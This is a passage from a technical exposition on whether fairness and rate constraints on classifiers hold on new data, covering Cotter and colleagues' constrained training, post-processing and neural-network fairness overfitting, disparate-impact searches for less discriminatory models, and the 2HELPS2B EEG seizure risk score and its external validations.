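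Cotter and colleagues impose rate constraints through a game between two players. One adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error plus a weighted sum of the constraint violations, and the other raises the weight of any constraint that the current model violates. The method returns a few models with a probability for each, and the deployed system uses these probabilities to pick a model at random for each case. Neither player's choices come with a proof that they are optimal.

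They tested twelve variants on seven datasets. The table gives results for their main method on the six datasets where they report violations on test data. A violation is the amount by which the model breaks the constraint it breaks most. All figures except the case counts are in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | Training cases | Rise in error: training | Rise in error: test | Test violation, free model | Training violation, constrained | Test violation, constrained |
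|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, linear | 31,647 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Adult, linear | 34,189 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| COMPAS, small neural network | 4,320 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Business matching, small neural network | 11,560 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 23.6 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Map queries, lattice model | 420,000 | −1.4 | −1.1 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Search filtering, lattice model | 1,282,532 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 32.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

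(A lattice model adds up many small interpolated look-up tables.)

The rise in training error was within 0.7 points of the rise in test error on every dataset. The match is closer than it was for the shallow trees on Günlük and colleagues' eleven datasets, and the samples here are much larger. The violations transfer to test data much less well than error does, because each one is an average over a subset rather than over everyone.

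In the two linear models, how well the constraint held on test data depended on the group. On the bank data, the constraint covered five age groups of equal size, each with more than 6,000 training cases, and the model that met it in training nearly met it on the test data. On Adult, the constraint required that people who earn over $50,000 have nearly the same chance of a correct prediction whether they are Black, White, male or female. For Black people in that income group, it was measured on 345 cases in training, 42 in validation and 179 in testing. The constrained model reduced the violation from 8.0 points to 1.8 in training, but on the test data its violation was as large as the unconstrained model's, and its error was no lower.

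That result deserves some caution. The other eleven variants on Adult all had a smaller test violation than the free model, though each also made slightly more mistakes. The free model's violation fell from 8.0 points in training to 5.6 in testing, although the model was not fitted to reduce it. With 179 positive test cases, a change of two or three points is ordinary noise.

The business-matching task was to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same real business. The model had to find at least 95% of true matches in each of 16 countries, among chains, and among other businesses. Across the eight variants that enforced the exact constraints, violations were 0 to 9.5 points on the training data and 7.5 to 19.3 points on the test data. Cotter and colleagues attribute the increase to the small size of some countries' data. Part of it also comes from reporting the worst of many constraints.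 If a model had a 95% chance of finding each true match, and the test set had 18 independent groups with 100 true matches each, the worst group would typically fall about four points short by chance.

Test error on this task therefore rose by 4.6 points for a model that still falls nine points short of the requirement somewhere. A model that met the requirement would probably have a larger increase. Four other variants replaced the counts in the constraints with a smooth approximation that tends to be too strict. They came much closer to meeting the requirement on new data, with test violations of at most 4.2 points, but their test error was 10 to 19 points above the unconstrained model's.

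On the map data, the constrained model made fewer training mistakes than the unconstrained one, so the unconstrained search must have failed to find the model with the fewest training mistakes. Part of any increase in error attributed to a constraint in the table could likewise come from the optimizer.

Their second study includes another linear model, which uses 140 features to predict whether a US community has a high crime rate and was trained on 1,459 cases. The constraints limited the false alarm rate in each of eight groups of communities, defined by racial make-up. They raised training error by 3.2 points and test error by 3.1. The constrained model met all eight limits in training. In testing, its largest violation was 2.2 points, compared with 30.0 for the unconstrained model.

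### Enforcing the requirement on a second sample

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) address this in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* by giving each player a different sample. One player fits the parameters on the training data. The other sets the constraint weights using only a validation sample, raising a weight whenever the model violates that constraint on the validation sample.

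The validation sample then influences the model only through $m$ numbers, one weight per constraint. If those weights come from a finite grid, the first player's answers to them form a finite list of models that doesn't depend on the validation sample. The finite-class bound applies to that list. Leaving out an approximation error $\epsilon$, the validation figures for all the constraints are then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, within

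$$B\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(10\tilde B/\epsilon) + \ln(2m/\delta)}{2n_{\text{val}}}}$$

of the true ones, where $n_{\text{val}}$ is the number of validation cases and $B$ and $\tilde B$ limit how much a single case can contribute. The number of models in the class doesn't appear, so the guarantee is the same for a five-item score and a neural network. The smallest group does still matter. When a constraint concerns a rate within a group, each case from that group counts in inverse proportion to the group's share of the data, and $B$ grows accordingly.

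They compared this with the ordinary method, which used all the same data for both purposes. The results are averages over 100 random splits.

| Dataset and model | Test violation: one sample | Test violation: two samples | Test error: one sample | Test error: two samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities, linear | 2.2 points | None | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Adult, neural network | 1.1 points | 0.5 points | 15.6% | 16.9% |
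| COMPAS, neural network | 3.8 points | 0.4 points | 35.3% | 37.8% |
| Business matching, lattice | 7.3 points | 7.2 points | 22.2% | 22.1% |

The second sample helped on three of the four datasets, but raised test error by 1.3 to 2.6 points. The model had only half the data to learn from and also had to satisfy the constraints more fully, and these figures don't show how much each contributed to the rise. On business matching, the method failed to satisfy the constraints even on the validation sample.

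In their simulations, Cotter and colleagues found that the advantage was greatest for neural networks with 100 hidden units and smallest for linear models. This fits the theory, because a linear model with few features has little capacity to meet a requirement by luck. There is therefore less for a second sample to correct, but using one still takes away as much training data.

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) found the same division with a different technique. Narla left the fitted models unchanged and chose a separate cut-off for each group to equalize selection rates, using the same records the models were trained on. On a health survey with race as the group, this reduced the difference in selection rates from 0.069 to 0.013 for logistic regression. For a random forest, which averages hundreds of deep trees, it increased the difference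 from 0.089 to 0.253.

The forest had fitted 99.6% of its training records correctly, so its scores for those records were far more extreme than its scores for new people. Cut-offs suited to the training scores therefore didn't suit the new people's scores. When Narla chose the cut-offs on a quarter of the training data that the forest hadn't seen, the difference fell from 0.086 to 0.037. The same change made a random forest on student grades succeed where it had failed before. For logistic regression and gradient boosting, holding data back gave a smaller improvement in all four comparisons.

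The grade figures are less reliable than they look because the whole dataset has only 395 students. If a fifth of them formed the test set, as in Narla's larger datasets, and half of those were selected, the measured selection rates for the two sexes would differ by about 0.09 on average even if the true rates were identical. The reported differences of 0.010 for logistic regression and 0.007 for the forest are therefore partly luck.

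### When the measurement fails instead of the model

Across eight evaluations from seven independent data sources, Narla's constraint reduced the difference between the highest and lowest groups' selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2. Four of the five failures came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test set, for example, had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and a group of one has a rate of either 0% or 100%. For logistic regression on that set, the difference rose from 0.545 to 0.714 under the constraint. When Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 test records, which made up 8 of the 1,235 records, the constraint reduced the difference from 0.385 to 0.187.

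Dropping small groups makes the measurement reliable, but then nobody checks how the model treats them. An analyst who drops them should report that the requirement is untested for those groups.

When the difference started below 0.05, the constraint increased it in three of four cases. Narla concludes that analysts should leave nearly equal models alone. But a change of objective may explain much of this result. The original models used the default cut-off, while the constrained ones used cut-offs that maximize balanced accuracy, which favours catching rare outcomes. On a set of farm loans, the predicted default rate rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19% for every type of business, and groups can differ more at 17% than at 2%. The change of objective also affects the reported losses of accuracy. To isolate the constraint's effect on accuracy, an analyst needs an unconstrained model that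 also maximizes balanced accuracy, and Narla didn't fit one.

### Neural networks

Large neural networks can meet a rate requirement on training data without learning anything that carries over to new data. If a network classifies every training case correctly, its training error rate is zero in every group, and therefore equal across groups.

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained a network on about 180,000 chest X-rays and compared its AUC for men and women. Averaged over five conditions, the difference was 0.002 on the training set and 0.047 on the test set. They also tried adding each of three penalties for unequal treatment to the training. Two of them increased the test difference, to 0.076 and 0.087. The third, a penalty on unequal average losses, reduced it to 0.028 but widened the differences between age groups.

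They then computed the penalties on held-out images instead. The test difference was again larger than without a penalty, at 0.054 to 0.091. The penalty shaped the whole network, so the held-out images became training data for millions of parameters. Cotter and colleagues' two-sample method succeeded with a different design, in which the second sample sets only a few weights.

The evidence that the network overfitted the held-out images is weak, though. Overfitting would have made the difference between men and women smaller on those images, but it was slightly larger, at 0.008 to 0.010 compared with 0.007. Cherepanova and colleagues also suggest that the penalties were poor stand-ins for a difference in AUC, which fits these numbers better. The test set also had only 234 images, about 105 of them of women. If a quarter of those 105 showed a given condition, an AUC of 0.8 would have a standard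 error of nearly 0.06.

Their face-recognition experiment is more convincing. They changed the training objective to separate women's faces more sharply, and the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photos of people in the training data. On 9,177 photos of 1,000 people who were not in the training data, the gap rose from 4.2 points to 8.1.

*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later measured the effect across sample sizes by training neural networks on COMPAS, without a fairness penalty and with each of three kinds. For all four methods, the difference between groups was larger on test data than on training data, particularly with few cases. Some penalties slightly narrowed this gap between training and testing, and others as much as doubled it.

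Their bound for demographic parity contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{n_0+2} + \frac{1}{n_1+2}$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of cases in the two groups. It is the most that changing one case can move the measured difference, and for a fixed total it is smallest when the groups are equal. If the requirement concerns error rates, the bound depends on the smallest of the four combinations of group and outcome.

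Laakom and colleagues therefore drew half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS cases and sex as the group, the difference on test data fell from 0.026 to 0.003 for one penalty, from 0.098 to 0.008 for another and from 0.136 to 0.126 for the third. They take this as support for their theory, but the sample sizes suggest another explanation. With only 250 cases, where overfitting is worst, balancing reduced the first two differences much less, from 0.056 to 0.042 and from 0.101 to 0.059. Balanced batches probably work largely by giving the penalty a steadier estimate during training. For networks, a low training figure for a rate requirement is therefore poor evidence that the requirement will hold on new data, and an analyst needs held-out cases from every group the requirement names.

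### Searching for less discriminatory models

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes how US law uses rate comparisons under the doctrine of disparate impact. A rejected loan applicant can show that a lender's rule approves one group less often than another. The lender can reply that the rule serves a legitimate purpose, such as predicting default. The applicant can still win by producing an alternative that serves the purpose equally well with a smaller disparity.

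Gillis, Meursault and Ustun proposed an exact search for such alternatives in 2024. Laufer and colleagues describe the method as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. It works on linear classifiers and a fixed dataset, and limits both the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Because the search is exact, it can certify that no permitted linear classifier has a smaller disparity on that dataset.

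A proof that no alternative exists carries over to new applicants with a smaller margin of error than an alternative found by a search. Suppose the data are the size of the census file, a tenth of the applicants belong to the smaller group, and the class has as many models as the five-feature census scores. Every model that a search might return then has a true difference in approval rates within about ten points of the measured one, so an alternative with a measured difference of 10 points could have a true difference of 20. The margin for a single model is only about three points, and it applies to a truly better alternative because that model doesn't depend on the sample. So if the search proves that no equally accurate model has a measured difference below 14 points, an alternative with a true difference of 10 would very probably have shown up, as long as the search allowed some tolerance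 on error.

That tolerance is also necessary because a lender may have chosen its model for having the lowest error on this same dataset. No alternative can then have a lower error on it, and models that would do just as well on new applicants will tend to look slightly worse.

Laufer and colleagues argue that, in general, measurements on existing data can't settle whether a model counts as an alternative. They prove that if no two applicants are identical, some rule has perfect accuracy on one dataset and zero disparity on another. The rule approves only the applicants who repaid in the first dataset and everyone in the second. It is useless for lending, but it passes any test that compares measured accuracy and disparity with the lender's figures. Banning rules that list individuals doesn't solve the problem, because a standard nearest-neighbour model, which copies the outcome of the most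 similar past case, is also perfectly accurate on its own training data.

They use two datasets because of how such cases unfold. By the time of a lawsuit, the court knows who applied and whom the lender approved, so it can measure disparity on real applicants. It can't measure accuracy on the same people, because repayment takes years to observe and nobody observes it for applicants the lender turned down. The court therefore has to measure accuracy on the older data that the lender used to build the model. Both sides have seen all of these data, so nothing is left to hold out.

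They propose a standard of reasonableness, under which a court projects how an alternative would perform in future, partly from its complexity relative to the lender's model. Their proof has much less force for a simple class, because no five-item score can memorize the outcomes of 32,561 people. If such a score matches the lender's accuracy on that many records and reduces the disparity by 15 points, the bounds imply that chance could explain only a small part of the result. Chance could explain much more of it if the reduction is two points or the smaller group has a few hundred members.

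They also ran experiments in which they randomly generated alternatives from the same kind of model. Some reduced disparity on data outside the sample, in some cases without becoming less useful to the lender. So better alternatives can exist, but it is hard to tell which apparent improvements are real.

Held-out data make that possible before a model goes into use. If 1,000 held-out applicants belong to the smaller group and the two models decide differently on 10% of them, a gain in that group's approval rate must reach 1.6 points to be significant at the one-sided 5% level, or 2.8 points if the lender keeps the best of 20 alternatives. Laufer and colleagues cite a formal method by Auerbach and colleagues for testing whether an alternative improves on a baseline's fairness. They also cite a warning by Black and colleagues about "D-hacking", in which lenders who need only report improvements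 on training data could manufacture them.

A lender also needs to know when it can stop looking. Suppose it retrains a model $k$ times with different random seeds and keeps the one with the smallest measured disparity. Let $p$ be the chance that another retraining would do better. If $p$ were large, the $k$ attempts would probably have found a better model already, since the chance that they would all miss is $(1-p)^k$. After 100 attempts, the lender can be 95% confident that $p$ is below 3%. The calculation needs no assumption about how disparities vary from one retraining to the next. It covers only the models that this procedure tends to produce, so a different set of features could still give a much better one. It also applies only to disparity as measured on the data that the lender used for the comparison.

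## A medical risk score built under clinicians' requirements

Most seizures in intensive care cause no visible convulsions, so hospitals look for them with continuous EEG, a long recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Neurologists search the recording for certain patterns, then decide how long to monitor the patient and whether to prescribe drugs. Ustun and Rudin worked with clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital to build a risk score from these patterns.

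The collaboration produced two scores. The first, 2HELPS2B, has six items. Struck, Ustun and colleagues describe how they fitted it with RiskSLIM in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (2017). The clinicians then asked for a quicker score, so Ustun and Rudin fitted one with four inputs. They used the four-input score to measure how much the clinicians' requirements reduced performance, but other hospitals have tested 2HELPS2B instead.

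### The recordings

Both scores come from 5,427 recordings, 12.5% of them from patients who had a seizure. Ustun and Rudin had 87 variables for each recording, covering the patient's history, other symptoms, and the presence and frequency of five EEG patterns.

Ustun and Rudin write that the recordings come from 41 hospitals, while the 2017 paper names only Emory, Brigham and Women's, and Yale. The 2017 paper also reports that 719 recordings, or 12.52% of the total, had seizures. That percentage implies a total of 5,742, which is also the sum of the counts in the paper's calibration plot, so one of the totals probably has two digits swapped. The difference is too small to affect the comparisons between models.

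Repeat recordings matter more, because the 5,427 recordings come from 4,772 patients, so about 650 are of someone already in the data. If Struck and colleagues' random cross-validation split was by recording rather than by patient, some patients were in both the training and the test part, which would make the cross-validated figures slightly too good.

The finite-class bound is too loose here to show how far to trust the training data. There are about 4.5 trillion ways to choose four of 87 variables, give each a nonzero whole number of points from −5 to 5, and add an intercept. With 5,427 recordings, the bound allows a gap of up to 5.4 percentage points between training and true error. A rule that always predicts "no seizure" is wrong on only 12.5% of recordings, so a gap that large would exceed most differences between scores. The bound doesn't cover the AUC either, so the team had to measure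 the gap.

### The clinicians' requirements

The clinicians had six kinds of requirement. To handle them, the solver uses a variable $\alpha_j$ for each input, which is 1 if the score uses input $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The inequality $-5\alpha_j \le \lambda_j \le 5\alpha_j$ makes the points $\lambda_j$ zero for any unused input. Each requirement becomes one or more further inequalities, and the table shows a simple way to write them.

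| Requirement | Example | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| At most four inputs | | $\sum_j \alpha_j \le 4$ |
| Signs that match medical knowledge | A prior seizure can't lower the risk | $\lambda_{\text{prior}} \ge 0$ |
| No redundant variables | Male or female, not both | $\alpha_{\text{male}} + \alpha_{\text{female}} \le 1$ |
| Specific patterns or any pattern | The frequency of one pattern, or the highest frequency of any, not both | $\alpha_{\text{one}} + \alpha_{\text{any}} \le 1$ |
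| Frequency as a number or as cut-offs | The frequency itself, or "at least 2 Hz", not both | $\alpha_{\text{number}} + \alpha_{\text{cut-off}} \le 1$ |
| At most two cut-offs per pattern | | $\sum_{\text{cut-offs}} \alpha_j \le 2$ |

These requirements all concern the model's form, so a model that meets them will still meet them on new patients. RiskSLIM solved the problem with all the requirements and certified the result in at most 20 minutes.

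The rival methods could apply the requirements only after fitting. Each one fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties, rounded the coefficients and discarded the scores that broke a requirement. Between 2% and 20% of the settings gave an acceptable score, depending on the method. Choosing among these scores and then estimating performance fairly took 33,000 fitted models per method. RiskSLIM needed six, one on all the data and one for each of five folds.

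Some choices used the data before cross-validation began. For 2HELPS2B, Struck and colleagues tried several cut-offs for the frequency of a pattern and kept the most predictive one, 2 Hz. As they describe it, their cross-validation repeated the search for points but not this step. The four-input project handled cut-offs better, because all of them were among the 87 variables and the solver chose among them again in every fold. But the clinicians wrote their new requirements after seeing a score built from the same recordings. Their reasons concerned ease of use, so this probably added little optimism to the error estimate, though no calculation can confirm that.

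### What the requirements cost

Ustun and Rudin compared the certified four-input score with logistic regressions and with the heuristic scores.

| Model | Inputs | Training AUC | Cross-validated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no requirements | 29 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| Logistic regression, signs only | 26 | 0.851 | 0.845 |
| Certified RiskSLIM score, all requirements | 4 | 0.806 | 0.801 |
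| Logistic regression, four inputs and signs | 4 | 0.771 | 0.742 |
| Heuristic score, all requirements | 3 | 0.767 | 0.745 |

The certified score's AUC is lower than the unconstrained logistic regression's by 0.044 on the training data and 0.043 in cross-validation. These differences are close because AUC drops by nearly the same amount from training to cross-validation for both models, 0.006 for the logistic regression and 0.005 for the certified score. In this project, the difference in training AUC was therefore an accurate estimate of the difference in cross-validation.

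The clinicians cared most about calibration, since doctors would choose treatments based on the predicted risks. The requirements had almost no effect on it. The certified score and the logistic regression both had a calibration error of 2.0% in training, and in cross-validation they had 2.5% and 2.6%, respectively. Requiring the right signs didn't reduce accuracy either.

The close match in AUC is also partly due to how the unconstrained model was chosen. Ustun and Rudin picked it from 1,100 candidates because it had the highest cross-validated AUC, and its penalty limited overfitting. An unpenalised logistic regression on all 87 variables would have fitted the training data better and probably lost more on new cases. The training comparison therefore came out right partly because cross-validation had already been used to choose the unconstrained model.

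Training and cross-validation also use the same patients. If these 5,427 recordings happen to favor the four-input score, both estimates will reflect it. An AUC of 0.80 on a sample of this size has a standard error of about 0.01, so the true loss in AUC could easily be 0.03 or 0.055, even though the two estimates agree to within 0.001.

A single project can show that a training comparison can work, but not how often it does. The conditions here were also favourable, with several thousand recordings, a solver that finished, and a few inputs that strongly predicted seizures. For example, 69% of patients with brief rhythmic discharges, one of the EEG patterns, had a seizure. When a few inputs stand out this clearly, searching for them adds little optimism to the training error. On Günlük and colleagues' eleven small datasets, by contrast, training comparisons were often wrong.

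### What the heuristics would have suggested

Without an exact solver, the clinicians' requirements would have looked much more expensive. The best heuristic scores that met them all had a cross-validated AUC of 0.745, which is 0.099 below the unconstrained model. The certified score shows that the requirements account for only 0.043 of that. The other 0.056 comes from the heuristics. (Ustun and Rudin's text gives 0.754 for the best heuristic, but their table has 0.745. Two heuristics tie at that figure, and 0.754 is the training AUC of one of them.)

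Training data would also have misled the analyst. The three-input heuristic score in the table has a training AUC of 0.767, so its apparent loss in AUC is 0.083, nearly twice the certified score's 0.044.

Someone who doubted the heuristic might have tested it by loosening the requirements. The four-input logistic regression has a cross-validated AUC of only 0.742, even though it can use fractional points and ignore the rules about redundancy and cut-offs. They would naturally conclude that whole numbers and the clinicians' detailed rules are harmless and that four inputs are too few.

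That conclusion is wrong. The certified score is a linear model with four inputs and permitted signs, so the logistic regression could have returned it. The score's training loss is 0.293 and the regression's is 0.325, so the search was at fault. Raising a penalty on the size of the coefficients reduces the regression to four inputs, but it doesn't find the best four or the best weights for them.

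Cross-validating the heuristic score would not have revealed that a much better score exists under the same rules. The heuristic score's training and cross-validated AUCs, 0.767 and 0.745, are fairly close, which suggests that its performance carries over to new cases, but finding out whether a better score exists takes a better search.

Exact search doesn't always improve the AUC this much. For 2HELPS2B, which had a limit of six inputs and fewer rules, Struck and colleagues compared RiskSLIM with a penalised logistic regression under the same constraints. The AUCs were nearly identical (0.819 and 0.821), but the calibration error was 2.7% for RiskSLIM and 8.9% for the regression. Heuristics seem to fall furthest behind exact search when the requirements are tight and interact with one another.

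### Four inputs or five

The clinicians also considered a fifth input, whether any pattern reached a frequency of 2 Hz. Ustun and Rudin's five-input score had a cross-validated AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.801 for four inputs, but its calibration error was worse, at 3.4% compared with 2.5%. In the worst case, a doctor would have to check many patterns for the fifth input, while the four-input score requires a search for only three. The team decided that the slight gain in AUC wasn't worth the extra time.

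It isn't clear that the gain was real. Across the five folds, the AUC of the four-input score ranged from 0.758 to 0.841, a spread more than five times the 0.015 difference between the scores. Chance would explain most of this spread, because each test fold contains only about 136 recordings with a seizure. With so few, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.023, and five such folds would typically span about 0.05. However, both scores were tested on the same patients in each fold, so a fold-by-fold comparison would have been more informative.

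The training objective could not have settled the choice, because loosening a limit never makes its best value worse. Ustun and Rudin justify the decision by the cross-validated figures and the time a doctor would need. This is consistent with their advice to check that performance generalizes, but it means their own example of choosing between two sets of requirements didn't rest on training performance.

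Each change in the clinicians' requirements also meant another run of the solver. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, write that users are rarely satisfied with the first model they see. They recommend letting users pick from a Rashomon set instead, and cite FasterRisk, a method that finds one for scoring systems. FasterRisk would have made the exchange with the clinicians faster, but the set would still come from one sample of recordings.

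### New hospitals and new uses

2HELPS2B had an AUC of 0.819 on all the recordings used to fit it and an average AUC of 0.819 in cross-validation. But cross-validation tests a score on recordings from the same hospitals and years as those used to fit it, so, as Rudin and colleagues point out, trusting it assumes that future data will be similar. The matching AUCs don't show how well the score will do if the patients or medical practice change.

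Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, tested it on 2,111 new patients from six centers in the United States and Belgium. The AUC was 0.804, with a 95% interval of 0.781 to 0.825. The calibration error rose from 2.7% to 4.0%. These are the predicted and observed shares of patients with a seizure, in percent:

| Score | Predicted | Observed, original recordings | Observed, new patients |
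|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 27 | 34 | 34 |
| 3 | 50 | 52 | 55 |
| 4 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| 5 or more | 88 | 84 | 93 |

The score held up well on the new patients, even though 22.3% of them had a seizure, compared with 12.5% in the original data. The risk at each score hardly changed, so the new group must have contained a larger share of patients with high scores. A risk score can stay accurate under that kind of change.

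The largest error, at a score of 2, was already visible in the original recordings, and the same shortfall of seven percentage points appeared in the new patients. RiskSLIM's formula multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7 for each additional point, and with whole-number points it can't be adjusted to fit one total better. The error comes from this rigid form rather than from overfitting, so the training data were enough to find it.

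The evidence for the score's stability has limits. The target was a calibration error below 5%, and although the estimate of 4.0% meets it, the interval runs from 2.8% to 6.2%. The fall in AUC was not statistically significant, but at 0.015 it was as large as the gain from the fifth input. (The 2020 paper gives the original AUC an interval of 0.815 to 0.868. That interval belongs to the unconstrained logistic regression in the 2017 paper. The one for 2HELPS2B was 0.799 to 0.849.)

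In the 2020 study, Struck and colleagues also addressed a difference between how the score was computed and how doctors would use it, which no test on the original data could have detected. The original study used the whole recording, which could include patterns that appeared after a seizure. A doctor deciding how long to monitor a patient has only the beginning of the recording, so they recomputed the score from the first hour and left out patients who had a seizure during it. The calibration error was 4.2%. Seizures later occurred in 3.1% of patients with a score of 0, 12.0% of those with a score of 1, and 26.6% of those with a score of 2 or more. The score predicts a risk of at least 27% for everyone in the last group, so it overstated the group's average risk.

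From these results they derived a monitoring rule of one hour of EEG for a score of 0, at least 12 hours for a score of 1 and at least 24 hours for 2 or more. Doctors can assess the score after one hour of monitoring, according to MDCalc's *2HELPS2B Score*, an online calculator.

Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, tested the score further from its original setting, on 670 short EEGs from one unit in Taiwan, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long. After excluding 26 that already showed a seizure, they found an AUC of 0.881 for seizures within 24 hours and 0.841 for seizures before the patient left the unit.

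Both figures are higher than the AUC on the data used to fit the score, but the task was probably easier. Doctors had ordered 39% of the EEGs to evaluate seizures. A prior seizure, one of the six items, was present in 79 of the 86 cases with a seizure in the next 24 hours and in 216 of the other 558. That item alone would have an AUC of about 0.77. Most of the seizures that Hsiao and colleagues counted were also convulsive, whereas *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients* (2020) notes that most seizures after such injuries show up only on an EEG. AUCs from different hospitals are therefore hard to compare, even for the same score.

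How many seizures a hospital finds depends on its patients and on how it monitors them. The review *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* cites a meta-analysis of more than 20,000 critically ill adults in which continuous EEG detected nonconvulsive seizures in 15.6% of patients overall and in 23.9% of those with central nervous system infections. Continuous EEG also detected more of these seizures than short recordings did, so the same patient might count as a seizure case in one hospital and not in another.

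Cross-validation was too optimistic for a score that predicts seizures in patients with encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. *Acute seizure risk in patients with encephalitis* reported a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 72% in internal cross-validation, which corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.69. In a later test on European patients, *International evaluation of the SEIZUre Risk in Encephalitis (SEIZURE) score* found an AUC of 0.62 for the basic version and 0.67 for the advanced one. These figures don't show whether the drop came from the change of population or from ordinary overfitting.

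Using a score can also change the data that people later test it on. Struck and colleagues regard selection bias as the largest potential limitation of their 2020 study, because hospitals don't give an EEG to every patient at risk. If hospitals screen more people because of the score, the typical screened patient will be different. And if doctors treat patients with high scores and prevent some of their seizures, the predicted risks will look too high even if they were right for untreated patients.

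All of this evidence from new patients concerns 2HELPS2B. The four-input score shares source data and several inputs with 2HELPS2B, so it might generalize about as well, but its AUC of 0.801 is still an estimate for patients like those in the original recordings.
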